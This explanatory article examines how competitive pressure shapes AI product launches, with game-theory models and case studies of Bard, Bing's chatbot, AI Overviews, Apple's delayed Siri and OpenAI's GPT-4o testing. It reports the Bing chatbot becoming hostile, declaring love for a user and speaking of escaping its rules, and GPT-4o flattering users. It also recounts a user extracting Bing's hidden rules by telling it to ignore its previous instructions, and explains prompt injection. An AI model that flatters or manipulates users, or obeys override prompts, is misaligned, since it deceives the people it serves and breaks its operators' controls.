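# Competitive pressure and fear of missing out in AI product launches, and how AI companies have responded

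## How one company's launch puts pressure on another

Competitive pressure in the AI industry is the real or expected loss of users, revenue, staff or funding to a rival that moves first. It has shaped AI product releases since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and larger companies began working on responses. Companies now often announce models in the same week as a competitor, sometimes in the same hour. They also enter product categories because a rival is already there. Fear of missing out is narrower. It means acting because rivals are acting, before there is any evidence that staying out would do harm.

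Much of this is ordinary competition, which gives customers better products and lower prices. It becomes a safety concern when a company shortens its testing to meet a launch date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists race dynamics among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because racing pushes companies to deploy systems before they have tested them adequately. This is a general claim about incentives, and it is often hard to tell whether a particular launch fits it, since companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a date.

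### The companies and their money

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train their own models. Google and Meta can fund AI with their advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, so they depend on AI customers and investors for money.

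Individuals mostly pay by monthly subscription, and businesses pay largely according to how much their staff and software use a model. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Both were up by nearly half from the previous quarter. Investors supply even larger sums. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI put off its listing until 2027 and was completing a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A month earlier, Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that a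 higher valuation was under discussion.

Anthropic must set this income against very large bills for computing power. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, about eleven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. The company was in no immediate trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public), counted $131 billion on hand even before the listing. But commitments on that scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and a rival's better model threatens that growth.

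### From a finished model to a release

Before releasing a trained model, a lab normally goes through several steps, whose order and length vary by company. Staff measure the model's abilities, such as programming, and test whether it will help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives users, and how it responds to a person in distress. In red-teaming, employees and outside specialists act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully. The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. If a test goes badly, engineers retrain the model or add filters. They should then test again, because these fixes can also change behaviour they weren't meant to affect.

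The lab describes its safety tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card, and normally publishes it at release. Before release, the product must also pass a launch gate, an internal check by someone with the authority to stop it. The gate's effectiveness depends on whether that person can still say no after the company has given the press or its own sales staff a launch date.

A company in a hurry can save time at nearly every step. It can give outside testers days instead of weeks, skip retesting after a fix, publish the system card late, or let an executive approve a launch that failed a required check. A launch is rushed if the company moved it to an earlier date, or cut or overruled testing to meet a date. An earlier date alone does not make the product more dangerous, since a lab can put more people on the tests or finish them early, but it leaves less time to respond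 if a test goes badly.

### What a rival's launch can cost

The most direct pressure is the risk of losing users. A person can open a different chatbot in seconds, and a business that buys several models through one cloud service can easily move its work between them. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, written just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, describes a lead that passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between one autumn and the following spring. Business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. By the third quarter, OpenAI had regained momentum.

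It is hard to say how much of that swing came from launches. The Bloomberg story credits OpenAI's recovery to a combination of new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, but also mentions Anthropic's data-retention issues and claims that business is slack in summer. Anthropic's growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which still added some $5 billion of quarterly revenue. In a market growing this quickly, a rival's good launch may draw away some of the customers a lab hoped to win, while most of its existing customers stay.

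PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, has a half-life of six to twelve months, and that obstacles to switching last longer. Once a business has built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the way it tests and releases software, it will not switch for a slightly better model. If PitchBook is right, a lab that launches eight weeks late in an established category loses mainly casual users. In a new category, the same argument favors launching early, because customers may find it hard to leave the first company to arrive.

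A launch also wins attention, and a competitor that announces on the same day takes a share of the coverage. Press attention is enough reason for a mirrored launch, a product or announcement that closely follows a rival's in the same category, even when the company would not have lost any customers. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* describes frequent leapfrogging and fierce price competition in 2025, and argues that success was starting to depend more on timing than on having the best model. It treats knowing when a technology is mature enough to deploy as part of good timing, so a company may have reason to wait.

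Investors add to the pressure because they pay for expected leadership. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, as Mills reports, that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures. Axios, citing other outlets, reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue and user targets, and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), even after the strong third quarter, annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company in that position has a reason to want its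 next product out early, but this is not evidence that OpenAI cut any work to do so.

Investors can apply this pressure without votes by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes the next round of fundraising more expensive. Anthropic's outside shareholders, for example, cannot vote a launch through. Under the share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic's charter also obliges it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

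The share price also affects recruitment, because frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares. Researchers tend to want to work on the strongest models, with the most computing power. A lab that seems to be falling behind can therefore lose the people it needs to catch up, and its managers may worry about this well before any customers leave.

### Three motives for answering

These costs explain why a company cares about a rival's launch, but not why it times its own launch as it does. Economists have described at least three motives for that timing.

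One source of pressure is the gain from moving first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modelled firms that choose when to adopt a new technology, each knowing that the other may adopt first. Suppose that being first would be most profitable in month twelve. A rival that expects this would rather be first in month eleven than second in month twelve, so the first firm considers month ten, and so on backwards. The process stops when being first means adopting so early, and at such cost, that it is worth no more than being second. The threat of pre-emption therefore removes the advantage the two firms were competing for, which is the "rent equalization" of the title.

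Fudenberg and Tirole identified two limits to this result. First, equalization holds for two firms but does not extend to larger groups in general, and there are more than two frontier labs. Second, if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, meaning that neither would do better by changing its own choice. So a race to be first is not inevitable even among firms that care only about profit. The problem is worse for AI launches than in the model, because a firm that adopts a machine too early bears the loss itself, whereas part of the harm from a poorly tested chatbot falls on users and third parties, and the company has less reason to take that harm into account.

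Companies may also launch products to imitate competitors. *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm follows others because it thinks they know something. If a competitor with good data on its users opens a shopping service, for example, a company may infer that people want to shop through a chatbot. In rivalry-based theories, a firm follows to keep level with competitors or to limit rivalry, and whether the product is a good idea matters less than the fact that the competitor has it. The two kinds of imitation can look identical at launch but lead to different decisions later. If the rival's product fails, a company that copied it for information should drop its own version, while one that copied it for parity has reason to keep its version as long as the rival does.

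The remaining motive, protecting one's reputation, belongs to managers more than to companies. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, and that this can be rational if they worry about their reputation in the job market. An executive who launches when everyone else does avoids the risk of being the only one who is wrong. This behaviour is wasteful for society because the ignored information, such as a worrying test result, never affects the decision.

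Scharfstein and Stein thought reputational copying occurs only if able managers tend to receive similar signals about the state of the world, so that agreeing with another manager looks like a sign of ability. In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the same model doesn't need this condition, except in degenerate cases. Reputational copying should then be more common than the original paper implied. It is also the hardest of these motives to document, because it concerns what managers knew and set aside, which few of them will write down.

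### Two labs and eight weeks

A small example shows the difference between wanting to get ahead and fearing being left behind. Two labs each have a finished model, and each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to launch now or test for eight more weeks. The payoffs are invented and include everything the lab itself cares about, such as damage to its reputation if an untested product goes wrong.

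| What the labs do | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 each | 10 each |
| One launches, one waits | 14 for the launcher, 4 for the other | 9 for the launcher, 4 for the other |
| Both launch | 7 each | 7 each |

In game A, each lab does better by launching, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, a lab gets 14 by launching and 10 by waiting. If the rival launches, the lab gets 7 by launching and 4 by waiting. Both labs therefore launch and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

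Game B differs only in that launching alone now brings 9, perhaps because a product with eight weeks' less testing embarrasses its maker. A lab that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, since 10 beats 9. But a lab that waits while its rival launches still gets 4, so its best choice depends on how likely the rival is to launch. If that chance is *p*, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* on average, or 10 − 6*p*, and launching is worth 9(1 − *p*) + 7*p*, or 9 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one quarter, and above that launching is better. At a 10% chance the lab should wait, with 9.4 against 8.8. If a rumour raises the chance to 30%, it should launch, with 8.4 against 8.2, even though neither product has changed and neither lab wants to be first.

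More rivals increase the pressure to launch. Suppose a lab has four competitors, each with an independent 10% chance of launching early, and that one early launch among them does as much harm as in the two-lab case. The chance that at least one launches early is about 34%, so the lab should launch, even though each rival is very likely to wait.

Labs launch early out of temptation in game A and out of fear in game B, so the remedies differ. Reassurance is useless in game A, because a lab that is certain its rival will wait has even more to gain by launching. Unilateral restraint, holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same, only gives the rival a payoff of 14. The remedy is to change the payoffs, for example through a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, with a penalty of more than 4 for launching early. In game B, no penalty is needed if each lab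 can credibly show the other that it is waiting. Restraint by one lab can even be enough if the rival sees and believes it, because the rival's best response is then to wait too.

Real labs do not know their payoffs exactly, they face each other repeatedly, and two of them may disagree about which game they are in. Researchers have studied richer versions in a laboratory experiment on racing and in a calibrated model of three labs. Both games can end with two early launches and 7 points each, so an observer cannot tell from the launches alone whether the labs acted out of temptation or fear.

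### How to tell that a launch was rushed

Evidence that competition rushed a launch comes in four grades of strength.

The strongest evidence is the company's own documents, including internal messages and plans, system cards, published policies and filings with regulators. They deserve most weight when they record something the company would have preferred to keep quiet, and less when the company wrote them to make an impression. Lawyers draft the list of risks in a prospectus partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so it includes many things that may never happen. Anthropic's warning that capabilities may outrun safety measures is good evidence that the company recognises the pressure, but no evidence that any particular launch was early.

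Press reports based on staff accounts come next. Employees may have been present when the decision was made, and reporters and editors usually have no stake in the answer. But the staff are often anonymous, and they may have a grievance or have seen only part of the decision. Agreement between outlets can also mislead. The Bloomberg story and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* both give OpenAI's quarterly revenue as $10 billion and attribute the figure to a person familiar with the matter, so a reader cannot tell whether the two outlets relied on the same person.

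Allegations in lawsuits rank lower because plaintiffs are trying to win and no court has yet tested their claims. An internal email quoted in a complaint counts as a company document, though the plaintiff's lawyers chose which sentences to quote.

The weakest evidence that one launch prompted another is that their dates are close. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) notes that earlier studies treated clustered trades as herding, though the traders might all have been reacting to the same public announcement. AI companies' launches can cluster for similar reasons, because the companies buy the same new chips at about the same time and plan around the same conferences and holidays. Launches also coincide by chance. If a lab has four rivals, and each independently releases something notable every six weeks, about half of the lab's launches will fall within three days of a rival's.

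When two companies make announcements minutes apart, coincidence is a poor explanation. But the timing shows only that one of them chose the moment with its rival in mind, not that it rushed. That company may have had a fully tested model ready for weeks and held it back until announcing it would hurt the competitor most. To show that a launch was rushed, one needs to know either the date the company first had in mind or which tests it planned but didn't run.

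## How Google, Microsoft and Apple answered ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within four months, Google and Microsoft had opened their own chatbots to the public. In June 2024 Apple announced a far more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, but could not deliver it on time. All three companies had large, profitable businesses to protect. Reporters, plaintiffs' lawyers and executives have since disclosed a good deal about how the companies made these decisions.

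### Google's code red

In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said the phrase wasn't his, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the alarm.

Google's researchers had developed the methods behind ChatGPT, and the company had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the general public. Google worried about false or offensive answers, but it also had a commercial reason to hold LaMDA back. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and as Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz, someone who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on an ad. ChatGPT weakened this commercial reason because Google now feared losing people from its search engine, and its ads, to another company's chatbot. If they were going to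 leave search for a chatbot anyway, Google would rather they used its own.

Grant and Metz described Google executives who worried about what might happen to search, but did not report that its use had fallen. Pichai still redirected the work of numerous groups, and the company reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content) and elsewhere to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

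### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In one of Google's promotional examples, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day as its shares fell by nearly 8%. Investors were probably also reacting to Microsoft's product, which they had just seen, and to Google's presentation in Paris that day, which many of them found thin.

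The main source on what Google knew about Bard's faults before releasing it is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and on 18 current and former workers. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that upheld the company's AI principles. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias, might be enough for a launch instead of 99%. Employees also said that leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an "experiment".

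Staff who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public as an experiment shortly afterwards.

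In a statement to Bloomberg disputing part of this, Gennai described adding risks to the reviewers' list and passing the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The statement does not contradict the central fact that reviewers objected and the company went ahead. It also shows that reviewers could only advise, and that the group with the power to stop the product included the people responsible for releasing it. Two employees said that ethics reviews were voluntary for many other products.

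Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right that it was safer. Bloomberg did not describe anyone harmed by following Bard's advice, and a limited release with warnings exposes fewer people than a full one. Even so, on this evidence Google rushed Bard's launch, because it lowered a testing threshold and overrode an evaluation to release products faster.

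Whether Google also moved the launch date forward is less certain. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that the product still had many issues at the time. This could mean that ChatGPT brought the launch forward. But Bard came out a few months after ChatGPT, so the remark is also consistent with Google keeping roughly to the date it would have chosen anyway.

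### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft had more to gain than Google from moving first, and less search business to lose if its chatbot behaved badly. Bing handled only about 3% of the world's searches, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, with early access to its newest model. When Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, Philippe Ockenden, one of its finance executives, told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's position resembles the temptation of game A in the example of the two labs.

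Microsoft's executives talked openly about speed. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, announced that a race in search was starting that day, and told The Verge that people should know Microsoft had made Google "dance". In an internal email that The New York Times quoted in April 2023, Sam Schillace, another executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first. Because Schillace was writing for colleagues, the email is better evidence of motive than anything Nadella said on stage, though it does not show which tests, if any, the Bing team skipped.

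Early users found odd behaviour. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and got it to reveal the hidden rules Microsoft had written for it, including its internal code name, Sydney. Another user asked for showings of a new film, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and became hostile when corrected. In the best-known exchange, which lasted about two hours, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot to describe its hidden desires. It wrote about wanting to be free of its rules, declared its love for Roose and argued that his marriage was unhappy.

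On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one answer. The company had found that very long conversations could confuse the model. A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a few strange exchanges make further strange replies more likely, and starting a new conversation removes those exchanges. The limit was crude because it also cut off long but harmless conversations, and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

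Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose that a company could not discover such things in the laboratory. He had a point, because a few hundred testers will never try everything that a million users try. But Microsoft had already been testing a chatbot called Sydney in some countries, and in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum that it was rude and misbehaving. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing its model into Bing without more training. If that is right, Microsoft may not have foreseen that the chatbot would declare its love for a user, but it knew in general terms that the model needed more work.

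Microsoft thus released Bing's chatbot too early, but the evidence that it also rushed the work comes mostly from the Journal's unnamed sources. The failures came from how the model behaved in use, and Microsoft could reduce them within days by changing a setting. The company did not withdraw the chatbot. It later renamed it Copilot and built similar assistants into Windows and its office software.

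### AI Overviews

Google did much the same with its own products. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had "shoved AI into everything in a panicked race", in a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer and blogger. Narayanan complained that neither company had considered which products would benefit. If so, their launches would be rivalry-based imitation.

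In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, machine-written summaries, above ordinary search results in the United States. Within days users were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The system had found pages that matched the question and summarised the jokes as serious advice. Ordinary search results can include the same pages, but they show the reader where each one comes from, whereas an Overview presented the joke as Google's answer.

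Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, responded at the end of the month. Google kept the feature but said it would detect nonsensical questions better, use less satire and fewer forum posts that might give misleading advice, and show fewer summaries for questions where they had not helped.

The evidence of haste is weaker here than it was for Bard. Google had offered an earlier version to volunteers for a year, and they had used it billions of times. Reid's explanation was that millions of people were now asking new kinds of questions, some of them meant to produce errors. A year is a fairly long trial, but it may have been the wrong test if volunteers ask different questions from the general public. Google could have widened the release more slowly. Competition may well explain why it did not, but no document or staff account comparable to those about Bard has established this.

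### Apple's missing Siri

Unlike Google and Microsoft, which released products that worked badly, Apple advertised features it had not finished. On 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference, it presented a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The most ambitious was a new version of Siri that would use information from the user's messages and appointments, recognize what was on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple promised the new Siri in the coming months but, as TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* pointed out, gave no exact release date in writing. It then promoted these features in advertisements for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September.

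In March 2025 Apple said that the more personal Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected a release in the coming year. Apple withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026).

Apple's fears are harder to establish than Google's, because the fullest account comes from people who are suing Apple. South Korea's public pension fund, the National Pension Service, leads a lawsuit on behalf of shareholders. In its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), the fund alleges that investors were disappointed with Apple's progress in AI after Google's and Microsoft's announcements, were waiting for a big one from Apple, and worried that iPhone owners had little reason to buy a newer model. On this theory, Apple Intelligence gave owners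 a reason to upgrade. The motive is plausible, since Apple earns much of its income from the iPhone and put the new Siri at the centre of the iPhone 16 campaign, but no court has tested the allegation.

Relying partly on former employees, the fund also alleges that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" and that its AI division acknowledged internally that it could not deliver the technology as advertised. Apple has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 that the work would take longer than expected, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple asks court to dismiss proposed class action over Siri AI fraud*, which cites a Reuters report. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said in interviews in June 2025 that the company had filmed working software for the conference, but that the first design never became reliable enough to release.

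These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A prototype may complete a task on camera but fail too often for daily use, so the company may call it working while an engineer calls it barely functional. The legal dispute is about what Apple's executives believed when they advertised the personal Siri. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that all the Apple Intelligence features Apple had demonstrated to journalists shipped, but journalists had seen the personal Siri only in a concept video (summarised in Willison, 2025). This suggests that somebody at Apple knew which features would work in a live demonstration, though it doesn't show who.

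Willison had a hunch that security contributed to the delay, though Apple never gave this as its reason. An assistant that reads a person's email and can act in other apps is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them. If he is right, Apple was prudent to hold the release back.

Whatever check Apple used before release kept a faulty assistant from reaching customers, but the advertisements had gone out months earlier. The harm was financial and fell on people who bought a phone for a feature it didn't have. Apple needed someone with the authority to stop an advertisement until the feature worked, because better testing of the finished product would not have protected these buyers. Bard's launch had elements of both failures, because Google announced it six weeks before opening it to the public and then released it over its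 reviewers' objections.

### The lawsuits against Apple

Buyers brought a separate class action for false advertising, *Landsheft v. Apple*, which Apple agreed to settle for $250 million. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and said it settled to stay focused on its products (9to5Mac, *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*). A judge gave preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, and the court will consider final approval on 24 February 2027 (Levine, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*).

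Owners should receive $25 for each eligible phone, or up to $95 if few people apply. Even the $25 payment depends on most owners not applying. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million, so if all of them claimed for one phone, each would receive less than $7 before legal fees. A $250 million payment is small for a company of Apple's size, and it may not discourage another early announcement that could sell millions of phones.

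The shareholders' case could cost Apple more. It could also reveal more, because the plaintiffs would be entitled to internal documents if the case went ahead. In August 2026, *Apple, Inc*, a page by the pension fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz, listed the arguments on Apple's motion to dismiss as complete, with no ruling.

Apple also put a different executive in charge of Siri in March 2025, and later decided to power the new version with Google's Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (February 2026) reported that the features might be delayed again, possibly to iOS 27, the iPhone operating system that Apple was due to present that June, two years after the original announcement.

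In the quarter that ended in September 2025, Apple reported more iPhone revenue than in any previous September quarter, even though the personal Siri was still missing. The delay therefore did not cause the collapse in sales that might have justified announcing the feature early. But according to Kessler Topaz, the investment bank Morgan Stanley downgraded Apple after a survey suggested that the missing Siri would put some people off upgrading, and the share price fell sharply.

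### Did the late start cost Google its position?

In December 2022, Google feared that chatbots were about to replace search and that the first company to offer one would keep the users. If both were true, Google should have lost searches and advertising income to OpenAI or Microsoft.

In April 2023 Fortune described the alarm at Google over news that Samsung might replace Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, ending a contract worth $3 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Samsung had shelved the idea. Bing had added a chatbot before Google did, but its share of the world's searches rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to the traffic-measuring company StatCounter. Schillace's rule that the first company wins did not hold in search, where Microsoft had applied it. Google's search revenue rose from $39.5 billion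 in the third quarter of 2022 to $56.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

Because it started late, Google lost the lead in chatbots, though it kept its lead in search. Goldman puts ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and Gemini, which had replaced Bard, at 650 million monthly users. The gap was wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the product every week. But Gemini was growing fast, and Gemini 3, released in November 2025, did so well on benchmarks that OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

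This does not prove that Google could safely have ignored ChatGPT. The code red did more than speed up Bard. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's best models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw positive changes afterwards. In April 2023 Google also merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind, which later built Gemini. Without the code red, Google's recovery might have come later or not at all.

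Releasing Bard early does not seem to have been necessary for Gemini 3's success, which rested on a stronger model and on Google's ability to put it into products with billions of users from the first day. Google could probably have had both if it had opened Bard in, say, the summer of 2023 instead of that March, over the reviewers' objections. By waiting, it might have missed some user feedback, and some investors might have lost patience. But the hurried products repeatedly damaged its reputation. Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and in early 2024 Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, for which Google admitted it had "missed the mark".

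Google could recover from a slow start because it already had the users, the money and the research staff. Its recovery is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same, because neither has an older business to fall back on.

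## OpenAI's GPT-4o: the launch of 2024 and the withdrawn update of 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, after safety staff had complained of too little time for testing. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Both times, managers went ahead despite some employees' doubts. OpenAI probably hurried in 2024 largely because of Google's conference. Competition played a less direct part in 2025, and that part can only be inferred.

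### Testing in a single week

In the spring of 2024, GPT-4o was the first big trial of OpenAI's new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Testers rate a model's potential for severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, as low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company can release a model only if it scores medium or below with safeguards in place.

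In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on this trial, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

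A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. The team member said a week had been enough to complete the evaluations, because the team had rehearsed and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. In April company leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But the team member conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

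The fallback plan was sensible, because swapping one model for another is much easier than cancelling a launch. But it could only work if somebody recognised a bad result in time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which studies the results and advises the leadership, had been told to expect limited time to do this.

OpenAI compressed its tests for catastrophic risk under the new framework into the single week, but its safety work on the model lasted longer. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned features that were not yet public, because Held said that OpenAI had withheld some multimedia functions for further safety work.

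### The date of Google's conference

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), a Fortune investigation, provides the best evidence on why OpenAI would not delay the launch. Its sources said OpenAI knew that Google would announce a batch of AI features on 14 May and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google and stop anyone concluding that Google was pulling ahead. One source said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she told them the date could not change.

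OpenAI denied this account and said that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's description of the testing, since OpenAI could have moved the date by a week if it depended only on readiness. The choice of day also fits the sources' account. Palazzolo and Huang were already suggesting in launch week, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google.

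The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch up when he learned the date of Google's event. Kahn and colleagues' sources do not mention a plan to launch later. OpenAI has denied causing the death.

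The launch was rushed whether or not the allegation is right, because staff cut the testing time to meet a fixed date. If the allegation is right, OpenAI also moved the launch earlier.

### A rating that came into question

Kahn and colleagues reported that the tests were not entirely complete on launch day, though the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. One source said a safety researcher later found that the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated it medium, and a high rating would have barred the release. The company said the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

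OpenAI may well have been right about the flaw. But the disagreement arose after the launch, when acting on a bad result would have meant withdrawing a popular product. Wide use is also poor evidence about persuasion, since people are unlikely to report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. Outsiders could not examine the company's reasoning until OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

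### Shorter tests for later models

Held's promise of more time did not end the arguments. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model designed for problems that require multi-step reasoning. Many of Murati's teams thought it was not ready, one source told Fortune, but their objections failed. According to the source, Altman wanted a quick release to show prospective investors that OpenAI still led the field, while the company was trying to raise up to $7 billion. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board's safety committee, said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation.

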